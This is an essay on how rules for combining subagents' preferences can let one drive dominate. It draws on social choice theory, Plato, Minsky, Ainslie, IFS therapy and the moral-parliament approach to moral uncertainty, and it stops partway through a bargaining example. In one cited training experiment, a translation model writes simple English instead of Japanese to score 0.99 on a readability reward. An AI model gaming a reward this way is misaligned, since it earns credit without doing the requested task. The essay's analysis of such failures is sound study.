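# Aggregation rules that protect minority drives inside an agent made of subagents

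## What it means for one drive to dominate an agent

An agent is anything that chooses between courses of action, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a piece of software. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists often describe a single agent as several parts that want different things and have to share one body or one output. A subagent is a part that an observer can usefully describe as having its own preferences over what the agent does. Its drive is what it pushes for, such as food, safety or a moral aim. Because the agent has to act as one, it needs an aggregation rule, which is a procedure that turns the subagents' preferences into a single choice. A subagent's weight is the share of influence the rule assigns to it, and the weights sum to one.

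One subagent dominates an agent when it settles nearly every choice, whatever the others prefer. Some combinations of rules and weights let the same drive win every time. A minority drive is one that has a small weight or that the other drives outvote on most choices. Its losses can matter a great deal to the whole agent. For example, an animal whose hunger always outranked its thirst would die of thirst.

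Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, modelled a procrastinator as two drives with different degrees of patience. A day of play is worth 0.5 to the play drive, which values each later day at half the day before. A day of work is worth 0.3 to the work drive, which takes off only a tenth for each day of delay. Adding the two drives' values gives 1.00 for playing every day, 3.00 for working every day, and 3.20 for playing today and working every day after. So the agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The same calculation gives the same answer tomorrow and every day after, so the agent never works and ends up with the plan worth 1.00.

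Something similar can happen when a developer trains a language model on two goals. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. They began with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training makes the answers with above-average total rewards more likely. Although the two rewards counted equally, a Llama model with three billion parameters went from 0.67 to 0.90 on readability while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one sample, the model wrote a short, simple English sentence instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability.

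Describing a system as a set of subagents may or may not match its mechanism. Pitis's two drives are equations that reproduce a pattern of behaviour, and they don't show whether a human brain has separate parts for work and play. In the translation experiment, the two rewards were separate pieces of the training program, but training produced a single network, and nobody located a "readability part" inside it. The match is much closer when engineers build an agent out of separate learners, each with its own reward, because each subagent is then a module.

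### Ten hours and two drives

Take an agent with ten hours to divide between drive A, with weight 0.7, and drive B, with weight 0.3. Each drive's utility, the number that measures how well an outcome serves it, is the hours it gets. The best-known aggregation rule is the weighted sum: multiply each subagent's utility by its weight, add, and pick the option with the highest total. If A gets *h* hours, B gets 10 − *h*, and the total is

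0.7*h* + 0.3(10 − *h*) = 3 + 0.4*h*

Each hour moved from B to A adds 0.4 to the total, so the rule gives A all ten hours. B gets none with its weight of 0.3, and it would still get none with a weight of 0.49.

With equal weights, the total is 5 however the agent divides the hours, so the rule gives the same score to giving everything to A, giving everything to B, and splitting the hours evenly. If A's weight rises even slightly, to 0.501, the total becomes 4.99 + 0.002*h, and A again takes all ten hours. *SAW* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in language-model training, where answers with quite different combinations of rewards can receive identical training signals once a program has added the rewards together.

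The all-or-nothing result depends on utility rising in proportion to hours. If each drive's utility were instead the square root of its hours, the first hour would be worth more than the tenth, and maximizing the weighted sum would give A about 8.4 hours and B about 1.6. Proportional utility is the harder case for a minority drive because B's first hour is worth no more to B than A's tenth is to A.

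### Why the weighted sum is the default

Much of the weighted sum's standing comes from a theorem about individuals in a society, which the economist John Harsanyi proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The mathematics does not require the individuals to be people, and Pitis also applies the theorem to one person's competing interests.

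The theorem assumes, to begin with, that each subagent's preferences obey expected utility theory. These preferences range over prospects, meaning options that carry chances of different outcomes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if prospect X matches or beats Y, and Y matches or beats Z, then X matches or beats Z.
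- Independence: mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both of two prospects does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if one prospect is better than a second and the second better than a third, some gamble between the first and third beats the second, and some other gamble between them falls short of it.

The agent as a whole must obey the same axioms. Its preferences must also satisfy a Pareto condition. If one prospect is at least as good as another for every subagent, it is at least as good for the agent, and if it is also better for some subagent, it is better for the agent. Pitis adds the often unstated assumption that the agent and all its subagents use the same probabilities. Under these conditions, the agent's utility must be a weighted sum of the subagents' utilities, with the same weights in every situation.

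Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof compares two coin tosses. It measures each drive from 0 (its worst outcome) to 1 (its best), and the agent from 0 (both drives at their worst) to 1 (both at their best). Suppose an outcome is worth *a* to drive A and *b* to drive B. In the first toss, heads brings that outcome and tails leaves both drives at 0. In the second, heads brings *a* to A and leaves B at 0, while tails brings *b* to B and leaves A at 0. Each drive faces the same chances in both tosses, so by the Pareto condition the tosses are equally good for the agent. Serving both drives together is therefore worth exactly as much to the agent as serving A alone plus serving B alone. These last two values are *a* and *b*, each multiplied by a constant, which is that drive's weight.

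The theorem also rules out an agent that cares whether its drives fare equally. Such an agent would prefer the first coin toss, where its drives do well or badly together, but the Pareto condition forbids that preference. Some philosophers therefore accept the condition when outcomes are certain and reject it when they are uncertain, while others reject independence. Relaxing the Pareto condition slightly makes little difference. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proved that if an agent violates it only within a small tolerance, the agent's utility stays within half that tolerance of some weighted sum.

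Differing beliefs cause more trouble. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine that Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Both would rather bet the whole cake on its colour than accept half for certain, because each estimates the bet's expected value at 27. A robot cannot carry out that bet if it keeps the weights on their utilities fixed as it learns the colour. Differing patience also causes trouble, as with the procrastinator. Pitis proved that if drives may discount the future at different rates, no aggregate can satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions, give every drive some influence and always stick to its own plans.

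Despite these limits, the weighted sum remains the usual starting point. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that technical work on AI alignment usually appeals to Harsanyi's theorem to justify combining people's preferences, a practice it criticises. The weighted sum is also practical because standard reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, maximises a single reward number, and a weighted sum of rewards is itself a single number. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that several other rules, including one that ranks the objectives in strict order of priority, cannot be expressed as a single reward except in degenerate cases.

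Harsanyi's theorem shows that weights exist but does not determine what they should be. In the ten-hour example, no choice of weights makes a division of seven hours to three the unique best option, even though that division wastes nothing, since neither drive could gain without a loss to the other. If the weights are unequal, the drive with the larger weight gets all ten hours, and if they are equal, every division ties.

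### Arrow's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem uses utilities, while the economist Kenneth Arrow asked what a rule can do with rankings alone. Even with only three drives, a majority vote over rankings can fail to pick a best option. Suppose hunger ranks cooking above sleeping above locking the doors, fatigue ranks sleeping above locking the doors above cooking, and safety ranks locking the doors above cooking above sleeping. Cooking then beats sleeping, sleeping beats locking the doors, and locking the doors beats cooking, so every option loses to another.

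Arrow proved that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives, with subagents in place of people, there are five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule can handle any combination of rankings.
- Ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if every subagent strictly prefers one option to another, so does the agent.
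- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the agent ranks two options depends, as far as the subagents' preferences go, only on how they rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no subagent whose strict preferences the agent's ranking always follows.

With more than two options, no rule meets all five.

A drive can dominate an agent without being a dictator in Arrow's sense. The weighted sum has no dictator, because B prevails whenever it has more than 7/3 times as much at stake as A. But in the ten-hour example the two drives always have equal stakes, so A wins every time. Conversely, a drive can win every time without dominating. The Stanford entry describes a hypothetical committee member who always adopts the views of whoever sits nearest. On a committee of three that votes by majority, this member is never on the losing side but controls nothing. Whether a drive dominates depends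 on what the agent would do if the other drives' preferences changed.

How far the theorem applies inside one mind is debatable. Kenneth May used it in 1954 to explain why a person's preferences sometimes form cycles. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that a moral value, unlike a person, can rank a given set of options only one way, so a rule for weighing values need not handle every combination of rankings. The objection is weaker for bodily drives, since hunger ranks the same options differently before and after a meal. Researchers have also derived a similar impossibility result for agents built from modules.

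### Comparing one drive's units with another's

One response to Arrow's impossibility theorem is to let the subagents report how strongly they prefer each option. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that this does not avoid the impossibility unless one individual's strength of preference can be compared with another's. Subagents' scales are comparable if it makes sense to weigh one unit of value for one subagent against one unit for another.

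In the ten-hour example, multiplying drive B's numbers by ten, so that an hour counts as 10 instead of 1, leaves B's preferences unchanged, including its preferences between gambles. But the total is now 0.7*h* + 0.3 × 10(10 − *h*) = 30 − 2.3*h*, so B gets all ten hours. A weight of 0.3 therefore means little until someone fixes the units, and Harsanyi's theorem does not fix them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, and that one can build the weights into the scales instead of the formula.

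The readability reward dominated the training of the translation models in the same way. Ichihara and colleagues proved that, under GRPO, rewards that vary more from answer to answer have more influence on training. For two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, their formula gives correlations with the training signal of about 0.20 and 0.98. They propose dividing each reward by its standard deviation before adding them, which brings both correlations to 0.71. With this change, the Llama model scored 0.66 for accuracy and 0.69 for readability. A second language model, used as a judge, rated its translations better than the untrained model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for plain GRPO.

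Rescaling corrects a mismatch of units, but it would not help drive B. The two drives' utilities, measured in hours, already have the same spread, so dividing each by its spread changes nothing and A still gets the whole day.

### Five meanings of protection

Protecting a minority drive can mean any of five things, and a rule can provide one without the others.

The most direct protection is a guaranteed share, where B gets, say, three of the ten hours every day, whatever A's preferences are. A 30% chance each day of taking all ten hours would also give B an average of three hours a day, but B would get nothing on most days, and the chance of it getting nothing for ten days in a row is about 3%. A gap that long may be tolerable if B is a hobby but fatal if B is thirst.

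A veto is a power to block. B might refuse any division that leaves it less than two hours, and what it then receives depends on what happens when the subagents fail to agree. Nash bargaining is a rule based on gains over that same outcome. A veto can also cover only some choices. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Sen's idea of a "protected domain" to AI training. A protected domain is a set of choices private to one individual, on which that individual's preference must prevail. Sen proved that no rule can give such a domain to two individuals, handle every combination of preferences and also respect unanimity.

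A limit on the worst loss caps how badly things can go for a drive, regardless of how much time or other resource it receives. In the ten-hour example, this is equivalent to a guaranteed share because utility is measured in hours. Elsewhere the two differ. A safety drive may need no time on most days and the entire day when the house is on fire, so a guaranteed three hours every day would be too much on most days and too little during a fire.

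Continued access to learning matters when subagents improve with experience. Ichihara and colleagues also ran a simple test with fifty possible actions and three rewards that differed greatly in variability, and plain GRPO learned the two less variable rewards slowly or not at all. If B never gets an hour, the agent may never find out what B could do with one, and B may keep losing even after its weight has risen. Letting B decide what the agent does on one day in twenty, and learn from the result, could be enough to protect it in this sense.

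## Plato's divided soul and later accounts of inner rule

Philosophers compared ways of governing a divided mind long before economists proved theorems about it. In Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, Socrates looks for justice first in a city and then in one person's soul. He divides the soul into three parts. Reason calculates, appetite gives rise to desires for things like food, drink, sex and money, and spirit is the source of anger and pride. Plato later ranks five kinds of soul, each matching a form of government. Each kind has its own way of settling conflicts between desires, which amounts to an aggregation rule.

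### Why Plato thought the soul has parts

The argument in Book IV starts from the principle that one thing cannot act in opposite ways toward the same object, at the same time and with the same part of itself. An archer who pushes and pulls a bow at once uses one hand to push and the other to pull. Similarly, some people are thirsty but refuse to drink. Thirst pulls them toward drinking, so something else must hold them back. The refusal usually comes from calculation, so Plato calls its source "reason". He calls the source of the thirst "appetite".

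Plato insists that thirst is a desire for drink and nothing more specific, such as good drink or healthy drink. His argument for a divided soul depends on this. If thirst were a desire for good drink, a thirsty person who refused dirty water would not be in conflict, because they would never have desired that water.

Plato argues separately that spirit is distinct from appetite and reason. Leontius passes some corpses at the place of execution, wants to look and is disgusted at himself for it. He covers his head for a while, then gives in, runs up and curses his own eyes. His anger opposes his appetite, so the two must differ. Spirit also differs from reason, since small children and animals have plenty of anger and little or no reason.

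### Three ways to rule a soul

In the best soul, reason rules because it alone knows "what is beneficial for each and for the whole". Spirit enforces reason's decisions, and together they watch appetite in case it grows strong enough to enslave them. How reason treats a weak desire depends on its type. Book VIII calls a desire necessary if people cannot get rid of it or if satisfying it does them good, as with the desire for plain food. Reason provides for necessary desires and trains the others away or keeps them small.

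The democratic man of Book VIII treats all his desires as equals. He hands control to whichever comes along, as if it had won a draw, and when it is satisfied he moves on to the next. He gets drunk one day and drinks only water another, exercises, idles, and dabbles in politics and philosophy. His soul is the most favorable of Plato's five to a weak desire, which gets its turn without having to beat a strong one. Some moral philosophers have since made choice by lottery a formal rule. But the democratic man has no real lottery with fixed chances, so a desire that turns up more often gets more turns. An aim that needs years of steady work, like philosophy, gets only short, scattered turns. And nothing prevents a desire from using its turn to shut out the rest.

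That last weakness ruins his son, the tyrannical man of Book IX. Bad company plants one great lust in him, and it kills or drives out any decent desire it finds. He spends his income, borrows, and then robs his parents. The lust fully dominates his other desires, but even it is left unsatisfied.

Plato gives several reasons for ranking the soul ruled by reason first and the tyrannical soul last. A soul ruled by one passion resembles a city under a tyrant, where the best members are slaves and the whole hardly ever does what it wants. The lover of wisdom is also the best judge of lives, because he has tasted the pleasures of all three parts of the soul, while lovers of money or honour have not tasted those of wisdom. Many bodily pleasures, moreover, are only relief from pain. Socrates calculates, by cubing nine, that the philosopher-king lives 729 times more pleasantly than the tyrant.

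In the middle of his ranking, Plato places the oligarchic soul, which wants money above all, higher than the democratic one. The oligarchic man satisfies only his necessary desires and suppresses the others because they would cost him money. This leaves more of his desires unsatisfied, but he keeps some order, and his better desires usually prevail over his worse ones. Someone who wanted to protect minority drives would probably rank the democratic soul higher.

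### Combat and constitution

Korsgaard (2008), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, contrasts two pictures of inner conflict. In the combat model, which she attributes to David Hume, reason and passion are forces that struggle for control, and the stronger one wins. In the constitutional model, which she finds in Plato and Kant, the parts of the soul have different jobs. Appetite makes a proposal, reason decides whether to act on it, and spirit carries out the decision. The strength of a desire does not by itself determine what the person does.

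Korsgaard prefers the second model because it explains what makes an action someone's own. If a desire overpowers everything else, something has happened inside the person, but it is hard to say that the person has acted. An action belongs to the whole person when it comes from the person's constitution. She illustrates the democratic soul with a student, Jeremy, who acts on each impulse in turn but satisfies none of them. He sits down to study, feels restless and goes for a walk. A bookshop draws him in, then a friend invites him to a bar, where the noise gives him a headache. He goes home without having had a drink, in too much pain to study.

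A constitution need not protect the parts it governs. In Korsgaard's procedure, appetite has a right to propose but no right to receive anything. In the ten-hour example from the previous section, drive B could ask for its hours every morning, and reason could refuse every time without breaking a rule. Plato accepts something like this for the city. When a character complains that the city's guardians will have a poor life, Socrates answers that the aim is the happiness of the whole city. He compares this to painting a statue, where the painter shouldn't give the eyes the most beautiful colour if they would then stop looking like eyes.

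Socrates is more generous to the parts in Book IX. He claims that when the whole soul follows reason, each part enjoys the best pleasures it is capable of. He compares the just person to a farmer who feeds and tames the gentle heads of a many-headed beast and stops the wild ones from growing. He also advises people not to go to bed with their appetites either starved or stuffed, because either will disturb their sleep.

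So Plato's constitution protects the drives that reason judges necessary or useful, but how well it protects them depends on how well reason judges. A dieter who underestimates how much food the body needs could starve even while reason rules as Plato prescribes, because hunger has no way to challenge reason's decision.

### Minsky's principle of non-compromise

In *3.1 Conflict*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described conflict among much simpler parts, which he called agents and arranged in layers. A child playing with blocks has a Builder, which wants the tower taller, and a Wrecker, which wants to smash it. Both work under Play-with-Blocks, which works under Play, and Play competes with Eat and Sleep. If Builder and Wrecker keep disagreeing, Play-with-Blocks weakens, eventually Play does too, and Eat or Sleep may then take over. Minsky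 called this the principle of non-compromise. By his definition, which Nygren reproduces in *Glossary of Terms*, the longer an agent's subordinates are in conflict, the more status the agent loses among its competitors.

This gives a weak part some leverage. Even if Wrecker can't beat Builder, it can hold out until both lose control. This protects Wrecker poorly, since it doesn't get its crash either. Both would do better with a deal in which Wrecker waits for one more block in return for a louder crash, but Minsky thought that the smallest agents know too little to negotiate, though larger ones might manage it.

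Eat and Sleep are better protected because they grow stronger the longer they go unsatisfied. Hunger that loses all morning will eventually win. A hobby or a moral aim may not build up this way, and if so, it could lose indefinitely.

A weak drive can also recruit a stronger one. In Minsky's example, he gets sleepy while working on a problem and imagines that a rival, Professor Challenger, is about to solve it, and his anger keeps him working. Plato's reason similarly uses spirit against appetite. Minsky thought minds need such roundabout methods because direct control would be dangerous. If the wish to work could switch off sleep, people would soon wear out their bodies.

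### Ainslie's bargaining between successive selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explained inner conflict by the way people value delayed rewards. He argued that they discount hyperbolically, which means that a reward loses value steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. A simple version, with the delay in days, is

value = reward / (1 + delay)

Suppose staying up late is worth 60 on the night itself, feeling rested is worth 100 the next morning, and a person discounts each value by dividing it by one plus the delay in days. Tonight, staying up is worth 60 and feeling rested tomorrow morning is worth 100/2 = 50, so the person stays up. Seen from tonight, staying up tomorrow night is worth 60/2 = 30 and feeling rested the following morning is worth 100/3 = 33.3, so the person plans to go to bed early tomorrow. But when tomorrow night comes, the values are 60 and 50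 again, and the person stays up again.

The procrastinator in the previous section needed two drives with different degrees of patience to have this trouble, but here one discounting formula is enough to cause it. Someone who instead halved a reward's value for each day of delay would compare 60 with 50 for tonight and 30 with 25 for tomorrow, and would plan to stay up every night without conflict.

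Ainslie treated the person as a series of selves, each in charge for a short time. Tonight's self cannot force tomorrow's to go to bed early, but it can set a precedent. If it expects later selves to do whatever it does now, it has to compare a run of late nights with a run of rested mornings. Over four nights, the late nights are worth 60 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 125, and the mornings are worth 50 + 33.3 + 25 + 20 = 128.3, so going to bed early wins even at the moment of temptation. Over three nights, going to bed early would still lose, by 108.3 to 110. For the person who halves values, adding more nights would never change the result.

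The selves face something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating once but does better over time if everyone cooperates. Each self cooperates because it expects one lapse to lead to more, so no separate faculty of willpower is needed.

The arrangement protects the interest in rested mornings, which would lose every night if the person decided each night separately. It depends heavily on what counts as a precedent. If the person decides that tonight doesn't count because it is a birthday, the comparison goes back to 60 against 50. Clear rules are therefore easier to keep than vague ones, and "never" is clearer than "not too often". But a "never" rule leaves the interest in late nights with nothing, and Ainslie warned that personal rules can become compulsions. A rule such as "only on Saturdays" is almost as clear and guarantees each interest some nights.

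### Internal Family Systems therapy

Plato's oligarchic man does not get rid of the desires he suppresses. They come out when he has someone else's money to spend, for example as the guardian of an orphan. Richard Schwartz's Internal Family Systems (IFS) therapy makes a similar but broader claim. It describes the mind as a set of parts and a separate Self, a calm and compassionate awareness. Some parts, called exiles, carry painful feelings such as childhood shame. Others, called protectors, try to keep the exiles out of awareness.

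In *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems*, Ally, Veltz and colleagues (2026) write that when a person accepts someone else's shaming as deserved, the exile's shame causes intense distress. The distress then sets off protective reactions, such as constant self-criticism, meant to keep the person acceptable to others. The online essay *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* describes the theory in terms of subagents. One subagent makes ordinary plans, and protectors override it when it seems to be heading toward something that was once catastrophic. This could explain why people sometimes keep doing things they know make no sense.

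In treatment, patients first learn to notice a part without being absorbed in it and to approach it with curiosity. They then revisit the painful memories that the exile carries. After that, according to Wikipedia's *Internal Family Systems Model*, the protector can take on a less extreme role. This process gives the exile attention, but no fixed share of control and no veto.

The evidence for the therapy is weak. *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment* (Joss, Comeau and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test, with 60 patients who had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Half joined a 16-week IFS programme and half a nature-based stress-reduction programme with the same number of sessions. The IFS patients attended more sessions and were more satisfied, but symptoms fell in both groups without a significant difference. With 30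 patients in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate difference, but it found no sign that working with parts relieved symptoms better than the alternative. The IFS Institute, the therapy's own training organisation, reports in *New Research Milestone* that its non-profit partner funded the trial and that the researchers worked independently.

Other studies are smaller. Ally and colleagues followed 30 patients, 24 of whom finished the study, and PTSD symptoms fell by about 0.6 standard deviations. The study had no control group, and they state that something other than the therapy could have caused the improvement. In an earlier pilot study of 37 women, which Matuschak summarises in *Internal family systems*, depression fell about as much with IFS as with cognitive behavioural therapy.

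Brownstone, Hunsicker and Greene (2024), in *Internal Family Systems*, counted only three studies with some support for the therapy, while 45,764 therapists in one online directory mentioned using it. They also warned that encouraging people to split themselves into parts could harm those who already have trouble telling what is real. But a 2025 review that Wikipedia cites called the method promising.

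Even a clear success in these trials would not show that suppressed parts come back disruptively. Both 2026 studies measured symptoms before and after treatment. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure how strongly people suppress a feeling and then see whether those people have the reactions that IFS predicts.

### Does inner conflict show that there are several agents?

The argument about thirst shows at most that two different things are at work in a thirsty person who won't drink, not that either of them thinks, chooses or has interests. Someone who wants a car to be both cheap and fast has conflicting aims but is still a single buyer. Paul Shorey's notes to his translation of Plato mention similar objections from two philosophers. René Descartes held that the soul is a unit and that what people call its lower part is really the body. Leslie Stephen thought it meaningless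 to speak of a conflict between reason and passion if that implies that reason is a faculty separate from the emotions.

Bernard Williams raised a further difficulty in 1973. Plato calls a soul temperate when its parts agree that reason ought to rule. But appetite can agree to this only if it understands it, so it seems to need a small reasoning part of its own, and the division would then start again inside appetite.

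One reply is that Plato also argues from children and animals, in whom anger can exist without reason. This is better evidence of separate parts than a struggle between them, but it doesn't show that the parts are agents. Roelofs offers a compromise in *You are both one self and many selves*. One person may have several conflicting selves if a self is a persona, something like a personality or a set of values that emerges from mental activity, but the conflict takes place within one self if a self is whatever underlies mental activity and makes it possible. For Korsgaard, an agent's unity comes from its constitution, so its parts can conflict while it remains one agent. Ainslie's selves don't need separate mechanisms in the brain, because a single way of discounting the future produces all of them.

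Some rules require more capable parts than others. The democratic soul's turn-taking works even if its desires are only urges that come and go. Bargaining requires parts that can understand an offer and keep to it, so it is possible between a person's evening and morning selves but not with an urge like thirst.

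## A parliament of moral theories

A person can be divided between moral theories as well as between appetites. Someone may think that only human welfare matters, but suspect that eating animals is wrong, and still have to decide what to eat. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and call a person's degree of belief in a theory their credence in it. If each theory counts as a subagent, the person's credence in it serves as its weight.

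The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a morally uncertain person should do whatever a parliament of imaginary delegates, each representing a moral theory, would decide. Unlike an urge such as thirst, these delegates can negotiate. Bostrom developed the idea with Toby Ord. Bostrom (2009) published a short sketch of it in *Moral uncertainty*, and Newberry and Ord (2021) worked it out in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

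In their version, each theory sends delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate before voting. They can trade a vote on one question for a vote on another, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote, and a lottery picks the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This is called proportional chances voting.

### Kira's dinner

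Newberry and Ord's main example is Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four views:

| View | Credence | Permitted dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare: only human welfare matters | 40% | Pie |
| Vertebrate Welfare: pigs matter too, but clams hardly at all | 30% | Linguine |
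| Animal Welfare: all animals matter, including clams | 10% | Curry |
| No Pork: eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Linguine or curry |

Under a rule called My Favourite Theory, Kira follows the view she finds most credible and orders the pie, although she is 60% confident that ordering it is wrong. My Favourite Option picks the linguine, which has the highest chance of being permissible at 50%, compared with 40% for the pie and 30% for the curry. Both rules ignore how much is at stake. On the Human Welfare view, Kira could lose a little pleasure, but on the Animal Welfare view, two of the three dishes involve killing creatures that matter.

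Maximising expected choiceworthiness does take stakes into account. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a theory, and the rule again sums these values, weighted by credence. Newberry and Ord give no scores, so suppose that all three welfare views value Kira's enjoyment at 2 for the pie, 1 for the linguine and 0 for the curry. Her credence in these views totals 80%, so on enjoyment alone the linguine beats the curry by 0.8. Her 10% credence in Animal Welfare takes 0.1 off the linguine's total for every point of harm to the clams, so the curry overtakes it if that harm exceeds 8 points. The pie drops below the curry once harm to the pig exceeds 4 points, even before No Pork counts against it.

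Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry too. Of its 100 delegates, 60 strongly oppose the pie and 10 strongly oppose the linguine, while nobody strongly opposes the curry. They present this as a reasonable guess, but it is open to doubt because the curry is the last choice of the 40 Human Welfare delegates. Without a deal, the pie would have a 40% chance of winning and the linguine at least 30%. On the scores above, those chances are worth at least 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 to the Human Welfare delegates and the curry is worth 0, so they would agree to the curry only in return for something else, such as votes on what Kira eats tomorrow.

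### What the lottery does for a minority

In the ten-hour example, drive A would have 70 delegates and drive B would have 30. Under plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins, A would take all ten hours and have no reason to offer B anything. Under proportional chances voting, A would take all ten hours with probability 0.7 and B would take them with probability 0.3. A would then have a reason to negotiate, because it could lose all ten hours to B.

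Whether they reach a deal depends on how utility rises with hours. If it rises in proportion, a fixed split of seven hours to three is worth exactly as much to each drive as the lottery, so neither gains by agreeing to it. But if each drive's utility is the square root of its hours, both prefer the split:

- For A, the lottery is worth 0.7 × √10 = 2.21 and the split is worth √7 = 2.65.
- For B, the lottery is worth 0.3 × √10 = 0.95 and the split is worth √3 = 1.73.

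Many other splits would also suit both drives. B values the lottery at no more than 0.9 guaranteed hours, so A could keep almost 9.1 hours by bargaining hard. The lottery gives B something to bargain with, but B's final share depends on how the bargaining goes.

Without negotiation, proportional chances voting amounts to random dictatorship, in which a lottery picks one voter to decide alone. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) gives an example of how badly this can fail. Three actions score 0, 99 and 100 under one theory, and 100, 99 and 0 under another. Delegates who could negotiate would easily settle on the middle action, which almost fully satisfies both theories, but a random dictator never chooses it.

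Negotiation helps less with their other objection. Suppose a theory with a credence of 0.1% favours shutting down the internet forever, which would be a disaster according to all the other theories. If the agent holds a lottery at every decision, the shutdown has a one in a thousand chance each time and about a 63% chance of happening within a thousand decisions. The other delegates could offer the theory's supporters concessions in return for dropping the shutdown, but then a theory that the agent hardly believes would gain influence because it is dangerous. Holding a single lottery over the agent's whole future conduct would reduce the risk, but Ecoffet and Lehman doubt this would work in practice, because different teams would deploy many agents, each with its own lottery.

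### Bargaining as if a lottery will decide

Bostrom and Ord's solution is to deceive the delegates, who negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes always wins. In the square-root example, all 100 delegates might agree to vote for the seven-to-three split, which then wins. An option with one vote in a thousand, like the internet shutdown, never wins.

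The deception fails if the delegates know the real rule. A's 70 delegates would vote for all ten hours, and B would have nothing to bargain with. Newberry and Ord concede that members of a real parliament would see through it, at least over time, but reply that the moral parliament is imaginary, so one can stipulate that its delegates never find out. This is a fair reply for a person doing a thought experiment, but it works less well for subagents that learn from experience, because A would eventually notice that it never loses a contested vote.

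Even ignorant delegates don't always protect B. When utility is proportional to hours, no deal makes both drives better off. If the delegates therefore vote for their own first choices, A wins by 70 votes to 30 and takes the whole day, every day. A real lottery would give B about three days in ten.

### Fanaticism and the scale of the stakes

When an agent maximises expected choiceworthiness, a theory with enormous stakes can determine its choices even if the agent hardly believes the theory. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Newberry and Ord's example is a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human. Someone with just 0.1% credence in this theory would have to consider a car trip that kills a thousand insects as bad as killing one person.

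In the parliament, such a theory gets one delegate in a thousand, however high its stakes are. The delegate can trade its vote on every other question for help with insects, but it can't get more votes by caring more.

This limit on influence causes a problem when there is only one decision to make. A participant in the online discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* imagined two theories with nearly equal credence. The slightly more credible theory marginally favours an option that the other regards as vastly worse than the alternative. The other theory's delegates have no other votes to trade, so the option wins. Other participants suggested having the delegates negotiate before they know which decisions will come up, or adding dummy bills to give the losing side votes to trade.

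Variance normalisation is a different remedy. It keeps the weighted sum but first rescales every theory's scores to have the same spread, as Ichihara and colleagues did with their two rewards. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by a million then doesn't change the result.

### Splitting a theory in two

A weakness of My Favourite Theory is that its result depends on how people count theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone who is 90% confident in utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about the most welfare, and 10% confident in egoism. If this person counts ten equally plausible variants of utilitarianism as separate theories, each has a credence of only 9%, so egoism becomes the favourite theory.

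Under other rules, a theory can gain influence by being split into variants. In an example from Ecoffet and Lehman, each theory has a voting budget equal to its credence, and casting a vote of size v uses up v² of that budget. Utilitarianism, with a credence of 60%, can cast a vote of √0.6 ≈ 0.77. Deontology, which judges actions by moral rules, has a credence of 40% and can cast √0.4 ≈ 0.63, so it loses. If someone divides deontology into two variants that agree on the case and have a credence of 20% each, the variants together cast 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89, and deontology wins.

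Counting delegates avoids both problems. Ninety utilitarian delegates have ninety votes whether they form one party or ten. In general, splitting a theory changes nothing if its influence rises in proportion to its credence. Ecoffet and Lehman get the same result in their voting rule by giving every theory an equal budget and then multiplying its votes by its credence.

### Choices that do not fit together

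A parliament that decides each pair of options separately can have cyclic preferences, as with the choice between cooking, sleeping and locking the doors. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect, but add that some such defect may be nearly unavoidable. Nick Beckstead showed that every approach to uncertainty about facts is either reckless about tiny chances of huge stakes, too timid about them, or intransitive.

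Deciding questions separately can also lead to a worse outcome by every theory's standards. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to work on preventing human extinction. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters more, and a common-sense theory, on which the killing matters more. The table gives the utilitarian score first and the common-sense score second.

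| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

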